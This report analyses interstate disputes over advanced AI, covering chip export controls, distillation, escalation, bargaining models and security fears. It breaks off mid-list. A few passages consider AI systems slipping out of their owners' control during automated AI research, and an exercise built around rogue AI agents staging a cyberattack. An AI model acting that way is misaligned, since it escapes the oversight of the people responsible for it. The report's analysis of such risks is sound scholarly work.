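# Sources of interstate conflict over advanced AI: security, status and ideology

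## What states dispute when they dispute AI

Governments dispute who may build or copy advanced AI (capabilities), who may buy or rent the chips it runs on (compute), and where it may act (deployment). Advanced AI here means the most capable general-purpose AI systems of the day. In the autumn of 2026, US agencies accused Chinese companies of copying American systems on an industrial scale, and the US government limited Chinese firms' ability to rent advanced chips through data centres in third countries. That same autumn, a conference in Geneva ended without agreement to negotiate a treaty on weapons that choose their own targets.

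A dispute here means an open disagreement between governments in which at least one demands that another change what it does or what it has. It need not involve force, and commerce ministries have handled most of the disputes so far. Even the name of the technology has become a topic at summits. The US government has preferred "super intelligence" since September 2026, when the White House said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed on the term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

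### Models, chips and data centres

An AI model is a program whose behaviour comes from a very large set of numbers called weights. Computers set the weights in a training run, feeding the model text, images or problems with checkable answers and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, estimates that training the largest current models took more than ten billion times as much computing as training the largest models of 2010.

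Compute is worth quarrelling over because models get steadily better as developers use more of it to train them. Since late 2024, developers have also been able to improve a finished model's answers by letting it compute for longer before it responds. A country short of compute therefore falls behind in both building and running models.

The calculations run mostly on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips first built for drawing images, which suit AI because they handle many pieces of data at once. US regulators measure a chip's power in total processing performance, or TPP. *How the new AI chip rule from the US will work*, a Khaleej Times explainer on a January 2025 rule that Washington has since rescinded, equates 790 million TPP with nearly 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 16,000 TPP per chip. Companies install the chips by the thousand in data centres, which are large buildings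 full of computers. The industry states the size of a data centre in units of electric power. Pruet and colleagues roughly estimate that the United States had more than five million GPUs working on AI by February 2026.

A company in Shanghai can rent chips in Malaysia over the network, so that only data crosses a border. Lawyers call this remote access, and it was long hard to fit under export control law, which requires a government licence to send listed goods or technology abroad. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the US Commerce Department that a firm providing computing capacity falls outside the export rules because it ships nothing to the user. The November 2026 chip rule is meant to close that gap.

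Governments restrict AI chips because chips are easier to control than software. Very few factories make them, each shipment has a buyer and a delivery address, and customs officers can inspect it. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them easily, and the owner may never notice because the original stays in place. Many developers simply publish their weights. American rule-making is consistent with this difference. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule which tightened chip licensing also removed the licensing control on the weights of advanced models. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the weights control belonged to the rescinded 2025 package, and The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the new rule's own text acknowledges the government never enforced that package. Chips are still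 hard to control, since smugglers move them and users abroad can rent access to them without importing them.

### Copying a model, releasing a weapon

A developer can copy part of what a model does without seeing its weights, using a technique called distillation. A powerful "teacher" model answers many questions, and the developer trains a smaller "student" model on the answers. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents and found that the practice had spread from academic experiments into mainstream industrial use, with official encouragement, according to The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*. The same article reports that distillation is not illegal, and that it can't reproduce a leading model's full capabilities or remove the need for a lot of computing power.

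The dispute over distillation grew through the summer of 2026. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. That month a senior White House official accused the Chinese company Moonshot AI of covertly copying the most advanced model of the American company Anthropic, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions. According to Prothom Alo's *Beijing says US firms train AI models on Chinese examples*, Beijing replied that the charges had no factual basis and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models.

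The two governments disagree partly about whether particular firms did what Washington says they did, but mostly about when distilling a model stops being ordinary practice and becomes theft. In Chengdu the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and said it was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but it made no commitments. Reuters' documents establish that Chinese developers distil American models, but they can't settle where theft begins.

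Disputes over deployment divide the world differently. On autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia, rivals on most other questions, were on the same side. The Geneva conference in November 2026 met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose 128 parties decide by consensus, so a single objector can block a decision. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons within a fairly short time, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the final report, and the conference settled for a promise to "elaborate" an instrument whose legal status is undecided. The experts have two years to do it. The month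 before the conference, 163 states had called for negotiations at the United Nations General Assembly, a figure that the Red Cross cites in Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026).

### Who holds what

No country makes advanced AI alone, which is why many governments have a say in who gets it. The United States has the strongest position. Its companies design the leading chips (mainly Nvidia, but also AMD and Intel), operate most of the largest data centres and train the most capable models. Its export rules also bind foreign companies that use American technology.

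The chips come mainly from Taiwan, where TSMC manufactures them to other firms' designs. TSMC depends on lithography machines from the Dutch firm ASML to print the circuits onto silicon. *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a 2025 Cairo Review essay very critical of American policy, says that the first sweeping US chip controls, in October 2022, drew the Netherlands and Japan into the dispute against their will, and that both continued to resist parts of the controls.

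China has strong models, a weaker chip industry and a powerful hold on raw materials. The strength of its models is disputed. Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China* reported that a US Commerce Department analysis put DeepSeek V4 Pro, a leading Chinese model, only about eight months behind the American frontier. Trump claimed in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half". China's hold on raw materials is easier to measure. The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026) cites US Geological Survey estimates that China produced 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium, about 80% of its natural graphite and 36% of its mined antimony in 2025. Makers of semiconductors, satellites and weapons need such materials.

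Countries that host data centres are also involved in these disputes. Malaysia is the main case in South-East Asia. According to an industry analyst in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, by January 2025 it was adding about three gigawatts of data-centre capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought that much of it served ByteDance and other Chinese companies. The United States now requires licences for advanced chips bound for Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use. The United Arab Emirates also faces a licence requirement, except for transactions among companies that the United States has approved in advance. These states have money, power stations or both, but they cannot fill a data centre with the best chips without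 American consent.

The European Union's strength is its market. Its AI Act and other digital laws set conditions for American companies that want to sell there, and Axios describes these laws as a persistent irritant. But European governments also want access to the best American models, and the European Parliament agreed in 2026 to soften and delay the AI rules.

### The ladder of escalation

A dispute escalates when a party moves to a costlier or more dangerous means. For AI the ladder has five rungs.

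1. Protest: a government objects in public and demands a change. When several US agencies issued a joint advisory on distillation in September 2026, China's Commerce Ministry called the allegations groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington acted on them, as Chen and Li (2026), in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, reported for the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.
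2. Restriction: a government withholds something the other wants, such as chips, licences or access to its market. The American chip controls since October 2022 belong here.
3. Retaliation: the target withholds something in return, often in a different market. In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, and most observers took this as an answer to the chip controls, according to VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026).
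4. Covert action: a state damages the other's AI programme and hides its hand. Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, list cyberattack, sabotage and assassination. Threats of punishment do little to deter such acts, because the victim may be unable to show who was responsible.
5. Force: an open strike on a data centre, or a war over the places where the chips come from. The Cairo Review essay imagines Beijing moving against Taiwan because it believes that American companies, using Taiwanese chips, are close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that equals people across most kinds of task. That is a scenario from an opponent of the chip controls, and no government has announced such a plan.

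The US-Chinese dispute is on the third rung but may not stay there. China suspended the minerals ban for a year in November 2025, after Trump and Xi met in South Korea, and on 24 November 2026 extended the suspension to 27 January 2027. The wider trade truce expires on 10 January. China's Commerce Ministry has said that the new chip rule violates understandings between the two leaders and has warned of countermeasures if the United States goes ahead with it.

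Not all of the retaliation concerns AI, however. China imposed controls on seven rare earth elements in April 2025 after American tariffs. The truce links the two disputes, so a tariff could bring back a minerals ban that began over chips. Escalation also does not always lead to further escalation. According to Bloomberg's account in The Straits Times, the Chinese export controls helped make Washington back down in 2025.

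### Why bargaining can fail

Any escalation beyond protest brings losses to both sides, so it is puzzling that governments escalate. If two governments can guess how a fight would end, they could agree on that result now and avoid the losses. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) put this puzzle in a form that much of the field still uses.

Suppose states A and B are dividing something worth 100. If they fight, A wins with probability 0.6, the winner takes everything, and each side loses 10 from the fighting. War is then worth 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 to A and 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30 to B. Any division that gives A between 50 and 70 leaves B between 30 and 50, so both states prefer it to war.

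The width of that range, 20, equals the value the war would destroy, so more destructive wars leave more room for a deal. An imbalance of power doesn't close the range. If A's chance of winning rises to 0.9, the range runs from 80 to 100, which is bad for B but still better than fighting. The same arithmetic applies to conflict without military force, because a chip ban that provokes a minerals ban also destroys value that the two sides could have divided.

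One reason bargaining fails is private information. Say B has a secret cyber weapon that cuts A's chance of victory to 0.3. War is then worth 60 to B, so B refuses any division that gives A more than 40. A doesn't know about the weapon and refuses anything below 50. B could tell A, but it would make the same claim if it had no weapon, and proving the claim might show A how to block the attack. Sarah Kreps, writing in the 2025 volume, thinks this sort of ignorance is the main danger in the race to AGI, because governments will misjudge each other as long as nobody can tell what a rival's systems can do.

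The other mechanism is the commitment problem, in which a bargain fails because one side will later have the power and the reason to break it. If B expects A's AI to make A far stronger next year, A's promise to respect today's division is worth little, and B may prefer to fight while it still can. The minerals truce has a mild version of this problem. Each side keeps its weapon ready and agrees to hold back for only a few months at a time, as one would expect from governments that don't trust each other's longer promises.

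Fearon also considered stakes that the parties cannot divide, though he gave this reason for war less weight and wrote of "essentially just two mechanisms". Suppose one side must get all 100 and the other nothing. Whoever gets nothing would rather fight, since war is worth 50 to A and 30 to B. If they drew lots and A had a 0.6 chance of winning, A could expect 60 and B 40, which is better than war for both. But the loser of the draw would again do better by fighting. The difficulty is keeping the promise to abide by the draw, and Powell (2006) concluded that indivisible stakes are really commitment problems.

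Compute, at least, can be divided finely, by the quantity and age of chips. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that Trump suggested in November 2026 that the United States might sell Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once better ones exist. Whether that would satisfy Beijing depends on why it wants the chips, which the model doesn't explain because it takes the 100 as given. A government may care about a chip because it fears what a rival's AI could do to it (security), because it wants others to recognise its rank (status), or because it cares whose values and form of government AI will serve (ideology).

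It seems plausible that states bargain differently depending on which of these reasons drives the dispute. Fear of a future shift in the balance of power is a commitment problem almost by definition, and inspectors who can check a promise might ease it. It is much less clear how inspectors could help when a state wants to be first. This raises two questions to check against the record. Does the type of issue predict how far a dispute will escalate? And does it predict whether the parties can settle the dispute by verification, that is, through an agreement that each side can check the other is keeping?

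## What an issue is, and how scholars classify issues

Answering either question requires first sorting disputes by what is at stake in them. Governments' public statements are an unreliable basis for this, because the reason a spokesman gives is often not the reason the government cares.

### Object, issue, motive and justification

Two invented neighbours, Orland and Tarsia, have connected power grids. Orland trains an AI system to run its power stations, and Tarsia demands that Orland switch it off. The object of the dispute is what the two governments are quarrelling over, which is the system. The issue is what Tarsia has at stake in it. Tarsian officials fear that Orland could use the system to black out their cities. Tarsia's president also has a personal motive, because he faces an election in the spring and does well in the polls whenever he stands up to Orland. The justification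 is the reason Tarsia's foreign ministry gives in public, which is that Orland's data centre takes too much water from a shared river.

Different concessions would address different parts of the dispute. If Orland halves its use of water, the ministry loses its justification and will probably find another. The president may drop the subject after the election, but his successor will inherit the same grid and the same fear. If Orland cuts the link between the system and the cross-border lines, and lets Tarsian engineers verify this, Tarsia will have little left to object to. Orland could also scrap the system. But if it is proud of being the first country in the region to build one, the system is a security issue for Tarsia and a status issue for Orland, and a mediator who considers only security will misjudge what Orland can accept.

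The line between issue and motive is the hardest to draw. The president wins votes by standing up to Orland only because voters already fear blackouts, so that motive depends on the issue. A sceptic could say that a state's issue is just its leaders' motives added up. In practice, though, an issue tends to outlast the people in office, and researchers can check whether it does when the government changes.

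The reason a government gives for an action can differ greatly from the issue behind it. In 2002, when a border closure followed a visit by the Dalai Lama, China's foreign ministry denied any connection and said that "technical issues" had stopped some trains, according to *Just Do It* (2024), an article on Chinese economic sanctions. A scholar who relied on the ministry's statement would have classified the episode as a railway problem and missed its connection to the visit.

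Scholars of conflict use the word "issue" more loosely than this report does. In *Bones of Contention*, Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues (2008) borrow an older definition of an issue as "a disputed point or question", so a river can itself be an issue. Their "issue" is roughly what this report calls an "object", and their "value", the reason the river matters, is roughly what this report calls an "issue". The difference matters because most of the large data sets sort disputes by object or by demand, and you can't infer from either why a government cares.

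### Why issues came late to the study of conflict

For a long time, most researchers explained conflict by the characteristics of states and pairs of states, such as their strength, system of government and trade, and didn't sort disputes by subject. In *What Are They Fighting For?*, Diehl (1992) reviewed the main theories and data sets and found that most of the theories ignored what states were arguing about, and that only a few of the data sets recorded it, in a limited way.

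Diehl gave several reasons why researchers had neglected issues. One was the realpolitik tradition, which holds that states pursue power whatever the occasion, so the subject of a quarrel matters little. Researchers had also overlooked the level at which leaders make decisions, and issues are hard to identify and measure. Diehl wanted researchers to record the issues in each dispute and their salience, meaning how much the parties care about them.

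In 1971, James Rosenau classified issues by whether their stakes were tangible or intangible. Tangible stakes are physical, such as land, oil or safety from attack, while intangible stakes include prestige and principles. Richard Mansbach and John Vasquez built on the idea of stakes and values in *In Search of Theory* (1981), which called for a study of world politics organised around issues. Rosenau's classification has an obvious problem because a single piece of territory can matter both for its oil and for its place in a nation's history.

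Hensel and colleagues list the values that an issue can hold for a state, partly adapting Mansbach and Vasquez. The tangible values are security, survival (food, water and shelter) and wealth. The intangible ones are culture or identity, equality or justice, independence, and status, which they define as the respect that others accord. An issue can score high on both kinds of value, on one or on neither. The Golan Heights score high on both, while the "Cod Wars" between Britain and Iceland over fishing were mainly tangible and Austria's complaints about the treatment of German speakers in Italy's South Tyrol were mainly intangible. American complaints about European subsidies to Airbus score low on both, because they matter to a few firms and hardly at all to most of the population.

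This list also allows the two sides in a dispute to have different stakes. When the United States tried to remove Fidel Castro, the stake for Washington was mostly influence or prestige, but for Castro's government it was physical survival and independence. Orland and Tarsia also have different stakes, and a scheme that gives each dispute one label cannot record that difference.

Kalevi Holsti's *Peace and War* (1991) lists dozens of issues that were at stake in wars since 1648. Hensel and colleagues call it the most comprehensive categorisation available, but they point out that Holsti described the issues that had led to war, not those that might, and offered no theory of how issues differ from one another.

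### Four boxes for two centuries of disputes

The most widely used data are the Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)*, or MID data, which cover 1816 to 2014. They include a dispute only if one state threatens, displays or uses military force against another. Coders then record whether each participant wants to change the status quo, and classify its demand as territory, policy, regime or other.

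Jackson, Owsiak and colleagues (2022), in *Getting to the Root of the Issue(s)*, argue that these four categories obscure more than they reveal. "Policy" covers the vast majority of disputes in which a state makes a demand, yet everything a government does, including invading its neighbour, is a policy. Disputes over maritime borders regularly appear in all four categories. This misplaces many disputes, since Mitchell and Prins (1999), in *Beyond territorial contiguity*, found that a large proportion of the militarised disputes between democracies from 1946 to 1992 concerned fisheries, maritime boundaries and marine resources. In 22.59% of the disputes between pairs of states from 1900 to 2010, neither side demanded a change, so the data record no issue for them.

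Even "territory" covers several different issues. *What They Fight For* reclassifies territorial disputes from 1816 to 2001 into six kinds, including contested ownership, border violations, and a kind that combines fishing rights with the hot pursuit of rebels.

Jackson and his co-authors re-examined the disputes of 1900 to 2010 and coded each pair of states, independently of the older categories, for five issues: land borders, maritime borders, islands, civil conflict and coups. They found that events in 37.58% of the disputes (about 1,050 of some 2,800) were connected to domestic armed conflict, for which the MID scheme has no category.

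Kenya and Somalia are their leading example. The two countries were rivals from 1963 to 1981, and scholars usually call the rivalry territorial because Somalia claimed Kenya's Northern Frontier District. But ethnic Somalis in the district had demanded to secede, and armed rebels had attacked Kenyan government installations before Somalia pressed its claim. The rebellion helped justify the claim, and domestic conflict kept triggering disputes after the rivalry officially ended. In the older data, those later disputes are classified under "policy" or have no recorded demand.

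"Connected" is a broad word, so the 37.58% measures how often civil conflict plays some part in a dispute between states. In *The Decline of Territory and the Rise of Civil War*, conference slides on an earlier stage of the work, Jackson, Goertz and colleagues (2018) explain that they counted a dispute only if organised, armed rebels were involved, and left out smugglers and unarmed protest. One of their examples is a minor clash in 2005 between Tajik troops and Kyrgyz civilians. It counts because the troops were on alert to keep armed rebels from crossing the border, but Tajikistan and Kyrgyzstan were not fighting over who should govern either country. Even with this broad definition, the figure shows that civil conflict plays a part in disputes between states far more often than the older scheme would suggest.

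In the slides' preliminary breakdown by period, territory figured in 53.3% of disputes from 1900 to the Second World War but only 28.3% after the Cold War, while the share connected to civil war rose from 26.1% to 50.5%. Scholars had built their theories around territory while what states disputed was changing, and their main data set had no category that could record the change.

### Counting claims and sanctions

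Starting from military force also leaves out every quarrel that stayed peaceful. The Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) Project, which Paul Hensel founded in 1997, starts with the claim instead. It includes a case when official representatives of one government explicitly contest something with another, whether or not anyone threatens force. In the 2008 data of Hensel and colleagues, only 141 of 1,687 peaceful attempts to settle a claim began during a militarised dispute or a war.

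ICOW covers four types of claim. Territorial claims concern sovereignty over a specific piece of land, river claims concern the use of a river, and maritime claims concern the use of a stretch of sea. Identity claims concern the treatment of an ethnic group that two states share. *The Issue Correlates of War (ICOW) Identity Claims Dataset, 1946-2021* (Hensel, Mitchell and colleagues, 2025) contains 111 cases in which one state demanded that another treat the group differently, grant it independence or let it join the demanding state. The project also had data on "regime claims", which are demands to remove another state's leader or political system, but the data covered only one region and nobody has added to it for years.

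These are types of object, but coders of territorial data also record something close to the issue. *The Issue Correlates of War Territorial Claims Data, 1816-2001* (Frederick, Hensel and Macaulay 2017) describes 843 claims and six indicators of why the land might matter. The three tangible indicators are natural resources, a strategic location and a resident population. The three intangible ones are whether a state regards the land as homeland, whether it has an ethnic, religious or similar tie to it, and whether it governed the land in the past two centuries. A claim gets one point for each indicator that applies to each of the two claimants, so scores range from 0 to 12, and researchers can separate the tangible points from the intangible ones. This is the best available model for AI disputes because it separates the object from the reasons for wanting it.

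Sanctions have their own data sets. The largest discussed here is Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES). *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi 2014) describes 1,412 cases in which a government threatened or imposed economic restrictions to change another government's policy. In 40% of the cases, the government only made a threat. Coders choose from fifteen issues, including improving human rights, containing military behaviour, trade practices and denying strategic materials, and can assign several to one case.

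The strategic materials item comes closest to AI chips. In the *EUSANCT Dataset* codebook, which builds on TIES, Weber and Schneider (2020) reserve it for sanctions meant to stop the target from "enhancing its political or military capabilities" by acquiring a certain good. Their examples are uranium, advanced weaponry, rocket technology and supercomputers, and a data centre full of AI chips is a kind of supercomputer.

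### Where an AI chip control would go

These data sets all end before the American chip controls of October 2022, so we have to imagine how a coder would classify those controls.

| Scheme | What it sorts | Where a chip control would go |
|---|---|---|
| Values list of Hensel and colleagues | What each party has at stake | Security, wealth, independence or status, depending on the party |
| Holsti | Issues behind wars since 1648 | Nowhere, because no war has followed |
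| MID data of the Correlates of War Project | Demands in disputes involving a threat or use of force | Nowhere at present; "policy" if a party threatened force |
| Issue Correlates of War Project | Official claims over land, rivers, sea and ethnic groups | Nowhere, because no claim type fits |
| TIES | Aims of economic sanctions | "Deny strategic materials", perhaps with "trade practices" |

Only the MID data have a category labelled "policy". But a chip control is a policy, and a government that objects to one is demanding that another government change it. Any scheme that classifies disputes by what a government demands will therefore put this dispute under "policy" or a narrower heading that means much the same.

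Suppose three governments demand that the United States lift the same export control on AI chips. The first thinks that without the chips its armed forces will fall behind a neighbour's. The second could manage without them but resents a rule that ranks it below its neighbours. The third believes that if only American companies can train the best models, its citizens will get their answers from systems that reflect American values. A researcher who classifies issues by what governments demand will put all three in the same category, although a promise that satisfied one might not satisfy the other two.

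TIES does a little better, since "deny strategic materials" at least describes the American government's aim. It doesn't explain why the denial matters, and the phrase "political or military capabilities" combines two possible reasons. The same heading would fit China's minerals ban, so both sides could get the same code even if their stakes differ. TIES also defines a sanction as an attempt to change the target's behaviour, but a government may simply want to keep the chips from arriving, whatever the target does. A strict coder could leave out such a control, even though the issue list has a heading for it.

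The American government's stated purpose for its controls is not enough to classify the issue, because it is only a justification until other evidence supports it. The Entity List, for example, is a US list of foreign organisations to which exports need a licence. *Temporal Graph Theoretic Analysis of Geopolitical Dynamics in the U.S. Entity List* (2025) may well be right that its listings serve national security and foreign policy, unlike ordinary trade barriers, but that purpose covers only the American side.

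### Security, status and ideology

Dividing issues into security, status and ideology can distinguish those three governments. A government has a security issue when it wants to avoid being attacked, coerced, overtaken in power or harmed by another state's AI. It has a status issue when it cares about its rank and about other states recognising that rank. It has an ideological issue when it cares which values, or which form of government, an AI system or the rules for AI will serve.

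Hensel and colleagues' list of issues includes security and status by name, and places ideological beliefs under culture and identity. This report defines security more broadly than they do, because it includes being overtaken in power as well as being in danger. The broader definition is risky because, as they complain, "power" and "security" are vague notions. If security means anything that worries a government, every dispute becomes a security dispute and the classification no longer distinguishes between them. A reasonable safeguard is to classify an issue as security only when the objecting state can name some harm the other state could do to it with the AI, or with the strength the AI brings.

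The scheme leaves out commercial gain. Chip companies want customers, and governments want to protect their own chip makers from foreign competitors. Hensel and colleagues rate most trade disputes as unimportant to anyone outside the industry concerned, which seems too low for chips, since so much else depends on them. Trade disputes are also common, and 48% of the cases in TIES are purely about trade.

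It also leaves out jurisdiction, or who has the right to make the rules. A Dutch minister could agree with every aim of the American chip controls and still think The Hague should decide what a Dutch company may sell. The nearest item in the older list is independence, the ability to make one's own policies. European digital laws cause the same kind of friction in the other direction.

A complaint about fairness is harder to classify, because a poor country that objects to a handful of companies owning most of the world's compute may want money, recognition or both.

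Leaving these things out keeps the scheme small enough to test, but a dispute over sales will then look like a weak case of conflict over security, status or ideology unless the analyst can answer "none of the three".

### Three tests

Each of the three tests proposed here involves judging what an objecting government would do if one fact changed and the rest stayed the same. The tests don't come from any of the published schemes, and nobody has checked whether two people using them would reach the same answers.

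Under the *harmlessness test*, an issue is one of security if the objection would lapse once someone showed that the system was harmless to the objector. Tarsia is a clear case, because it has no reason to keep objecting once its engineers have seen that the system can't affect the cross-border lines. "Harmless" has to cover indirect and later harm as well. An AI system that attacks nobody may still make its owner so much richer and better armed that the neighbours can no longer refuse its demands. To prove such a system harmless, the owner would have to show that it won't exploit that strength in future, which is the commitment problem again. The test only requires imagining this proof, so it can be applied even where nobody knows how to supply one.

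The *rank test* is whether the objection would lapse if the other side conceded rank but left capability unchanged. Tarsia might, for example, publicly recognise Orland as the region's leader in AI and back it to chair a regional AI council, but still insist that the system stay off. If Orland is content with that, its issue was status. The test can confirm a status issue more easily than it can rule one out, because sometimes the capability is itself the mark of rank. Orland might then refuse recognition without the capability even though its issue was status.

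The *same-values test* is whether the objection would lapse if a state with values like the objector's held the same capability. If it would, the issue may be ideological. But states with similar values are often friends, and a friend's AI is less frightening, so the objection could still be about danger. The harmlessness test should therefore come first, and a yes on the same-values test should count as evidence of ideology only if the objection would survive proof that the system was harmless.

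Even then the two can overlap. Suppose Tarsia is a monarchy and Orland a republic, and Tarsian schoolchildren start using an Orlandish chatbot that speaks well of republics. The king may see this as both an insult to Tarsia's values and a threat to his throne. Hensel and colleagues treat the survival of a regime as both a tangible and an intangible stake for the people in it, and it seems right to record both issues here.

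The tests can also miss the issues in a mixed dispute. If Tarsia fears blackouts and also resents Orland's lead, neither proof of harmlessness nor a concession of rank will end its objection on its own. Every test is then negative, although both issues are real. Three negative results can therefore mean that the dispute is mixed or that it concerns something outside the scheme. It helps to ask whether each concession would at least weaken the objection, and whether a combination of them would end it. If only an offer of money would end it, the stake is probably commercial. If the objector would willingly adopt the same restriction as its own law, the stake is probably jurisdiction.

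Analysts can look for evidence of what a dispute is about in the offers governments make and refuse, and in how they treat other foreign states with the same capability, since there is often more than one. If Tarsia turned down an offer of genuine inspection, that would count against the view that the dispute was only about security. If it had lived quietly for years beside another neighbour with the same system, the analyst would have to ask what was different about Orland. This evidence is useful because nobody can rerun a dispute with one fact changed, and officials asked what they would do in that case mostly give more justifications.

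## Security: fear of what another state's AI could do

When a dispute over AI involves security, a state may fear attack, coercion, an accident or being overtaken in power. An assurance that ends one of these fears may not affect the others. Tarsia, for example, could have all four fears about the AI system that runs Orland's power stations.

### Four fears

The simplest fear is that another state will attack using capabilities it gained from AI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how hackers could make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing power surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Such operations have so far required rare skills. *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack* (Sulmeyer, 2026) argues that a shortage of experts has been the main limit on the strategic effects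 of cyberattacks, and that AI will ease this shortage.

A state can coerce another by threatening an attack without carrying it out. If Orland could use AI to black out a Tarsian city, its negotiators could use that threat in trade talks. A government that wants concessions has to reveal enough of its capability to convince the target, whereas an attacker usually hides its weapon.

A state can also fear that a rival will overtake it in power, even if the rival builds no weapon. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect AI agents to do the work of skilled employees, so a country could enlarge its workforce by adding chips.

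The remaining fear is of an accident, or of an AI system that slips out of its owner's control. An accident could be as limited as Orland's software failing and taking down both countries' grids. A larger danger arises if a company lets AI systems do AI research with no people involved. Hendrycks and his co-authors imagine 10,000 copies of a system, each working at 100 times a person's pace. Even if progress sped up only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year, and people might no longer be able to follow what the systems were doing. The paper treats loss of control as the likely result of running such a process at full speed, but this is a judgement, since nobody has yet tried it in full.

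All four fears pass the harmlessness test, but each requires a different proof of harmlessness. Engineers who find that Orland's system can't reach the cross-border lines have ruled out one route of attack, but they haven't shown how strong Orland will be in ten years. Proof against an accident has to concern Orland's competence, because good intentions don't prevent accidents. A government can therefore fear an accident with an ally's AI, which makes this fear easier to distinguish from the other three.

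### A danger to the builder as well

If Orland's system fails, cities in both Orland and Tarsia will lose power, so both governments want it to be safe. Even rivals share this interest, but it may not slow them down once they are racing.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) analyzes a race to AGI with a mathematical model. In the model, if a catastrophe would harm every player equally, whoever caused it, that harm cancels out when each player compares racing with waiting. The paper calls this the "cancellation effect".

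Suppose there is a 10% chance that the first superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, ruins both states A and B. Each counts ruin as a loss of 1,000, so the expected loss is 100. Controlling the first system is worth 60, and coming second is worth nothing. If A races and builds the system first, its expected value is 60 − 100 = −40. If A waits, B builds the system anyway and A's expected value is −100. So A races, although it would rather nobody built the system, and B reasons the same way.

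The result depends on the danger staying the same whatever A does. If B used the extra time to test its system and the chance of ruin fell to 2%, A would lose only 20 by waiting, so waiting would be the better choice. This may be why other models leave more room for agreement. In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, Root (2026) adds risks that accumulate over time, such as misuse and loss of control, to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. A government has most reason to act on the shared interest when it expects its own caution to make its rival cautious too.

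Rivalry can also change how much danger officials will accept. Before the first atomic test, some scientists worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Hendrycks and colleagues recount that when Robert Oppenheimer asked the physicist Arthur Compton what risk was acceptable, Compton set the limit at three in a million. Germany had already surrendered by the time of the test, but they worry that governments in a close race would accept a risk of 10% or more.

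Other states might mistake an AI accident for a deliberate attack. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American officials advising the president during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of their main needs was to establish who or what was behind the attack. A government that guesses wrong could retaliate against a state that is itself a victim.

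### The security dilemma

Governments that don't want to fight can still come to fear each other. One state strengthens itself for protection, its neighbour can't be sure why and does the same, and both end up poorer and no safer. Scholars call this the security dilemma. It is mildest where defence is easier than attack and where defensive preparations, such as trenches along a border, look different from offensive ones.

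Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the 2025 volume by Kreps and colleagues, point out that the military and civilian uses of AI are deeply intertwined and often identical in function, whereas nuclear technology has visible facilities and a narrow range of uses. Miles Brundage, another contributor, doubts that anyone could tell from outside signs alone whether a data centre is doing civilian or military work. A government can use the same chips to search for new medicines or for flaws in a foreign power grid. If it wants only the medicines, it cannot easily show this, and its rival has to plan for both.

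Private ownership of AI does little to reassure other states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites research on how Chinese military writers reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. The writers consistently treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. The US government has since given them more reason to do so by awarding military AI contracts to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

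AI capabilities are also harder to compare than numbers of aircraft or missiles. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) point out that tests of what an AI system can do are imprecise and often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and each conclude that it was ahead. One of them might also enter a crisis without knowing that hackers had already broken into its systems. This is the private-information problem from the bargaining model, except that even the state that owns the AI may not know how well it works.

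Whether AI favours attack is less clear. Hendrycks and his co-authors think it does in biology, because a new pathogen spreads faster than anyone can develop a vaccine, and in cyberattacks on power and water systems, whose operators often leave known software flaws unrepaired for years. James Fearon, whose 1995 article introduced the bargaining model, guesses in his chapter of the 2025 volume that AI will favour the defender in a ground war, because attackers have to cross open ground and better surveillance and targeting make that deadlier. Both claims could be right, in which case a state could become harder to invade but easier to sabotage.

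What governments assume about each other can also worsen the dilemma. In 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first, and Trump has declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues think that China doesn't yet appear to be racing to superintelligence. If they are right, American preparations for a race could persuade Beijing to start one. Uncertainty about what a data centre is for matters mostly between governments that already distrust each other, so it magnifies existing fear more than it creates new fear.

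### From fear to preventive attack

A preventive attack is force used now to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. The argument that AI could provoke one has four premises:

1. Advanced AI could give the state that gets it first a decisive advantage.
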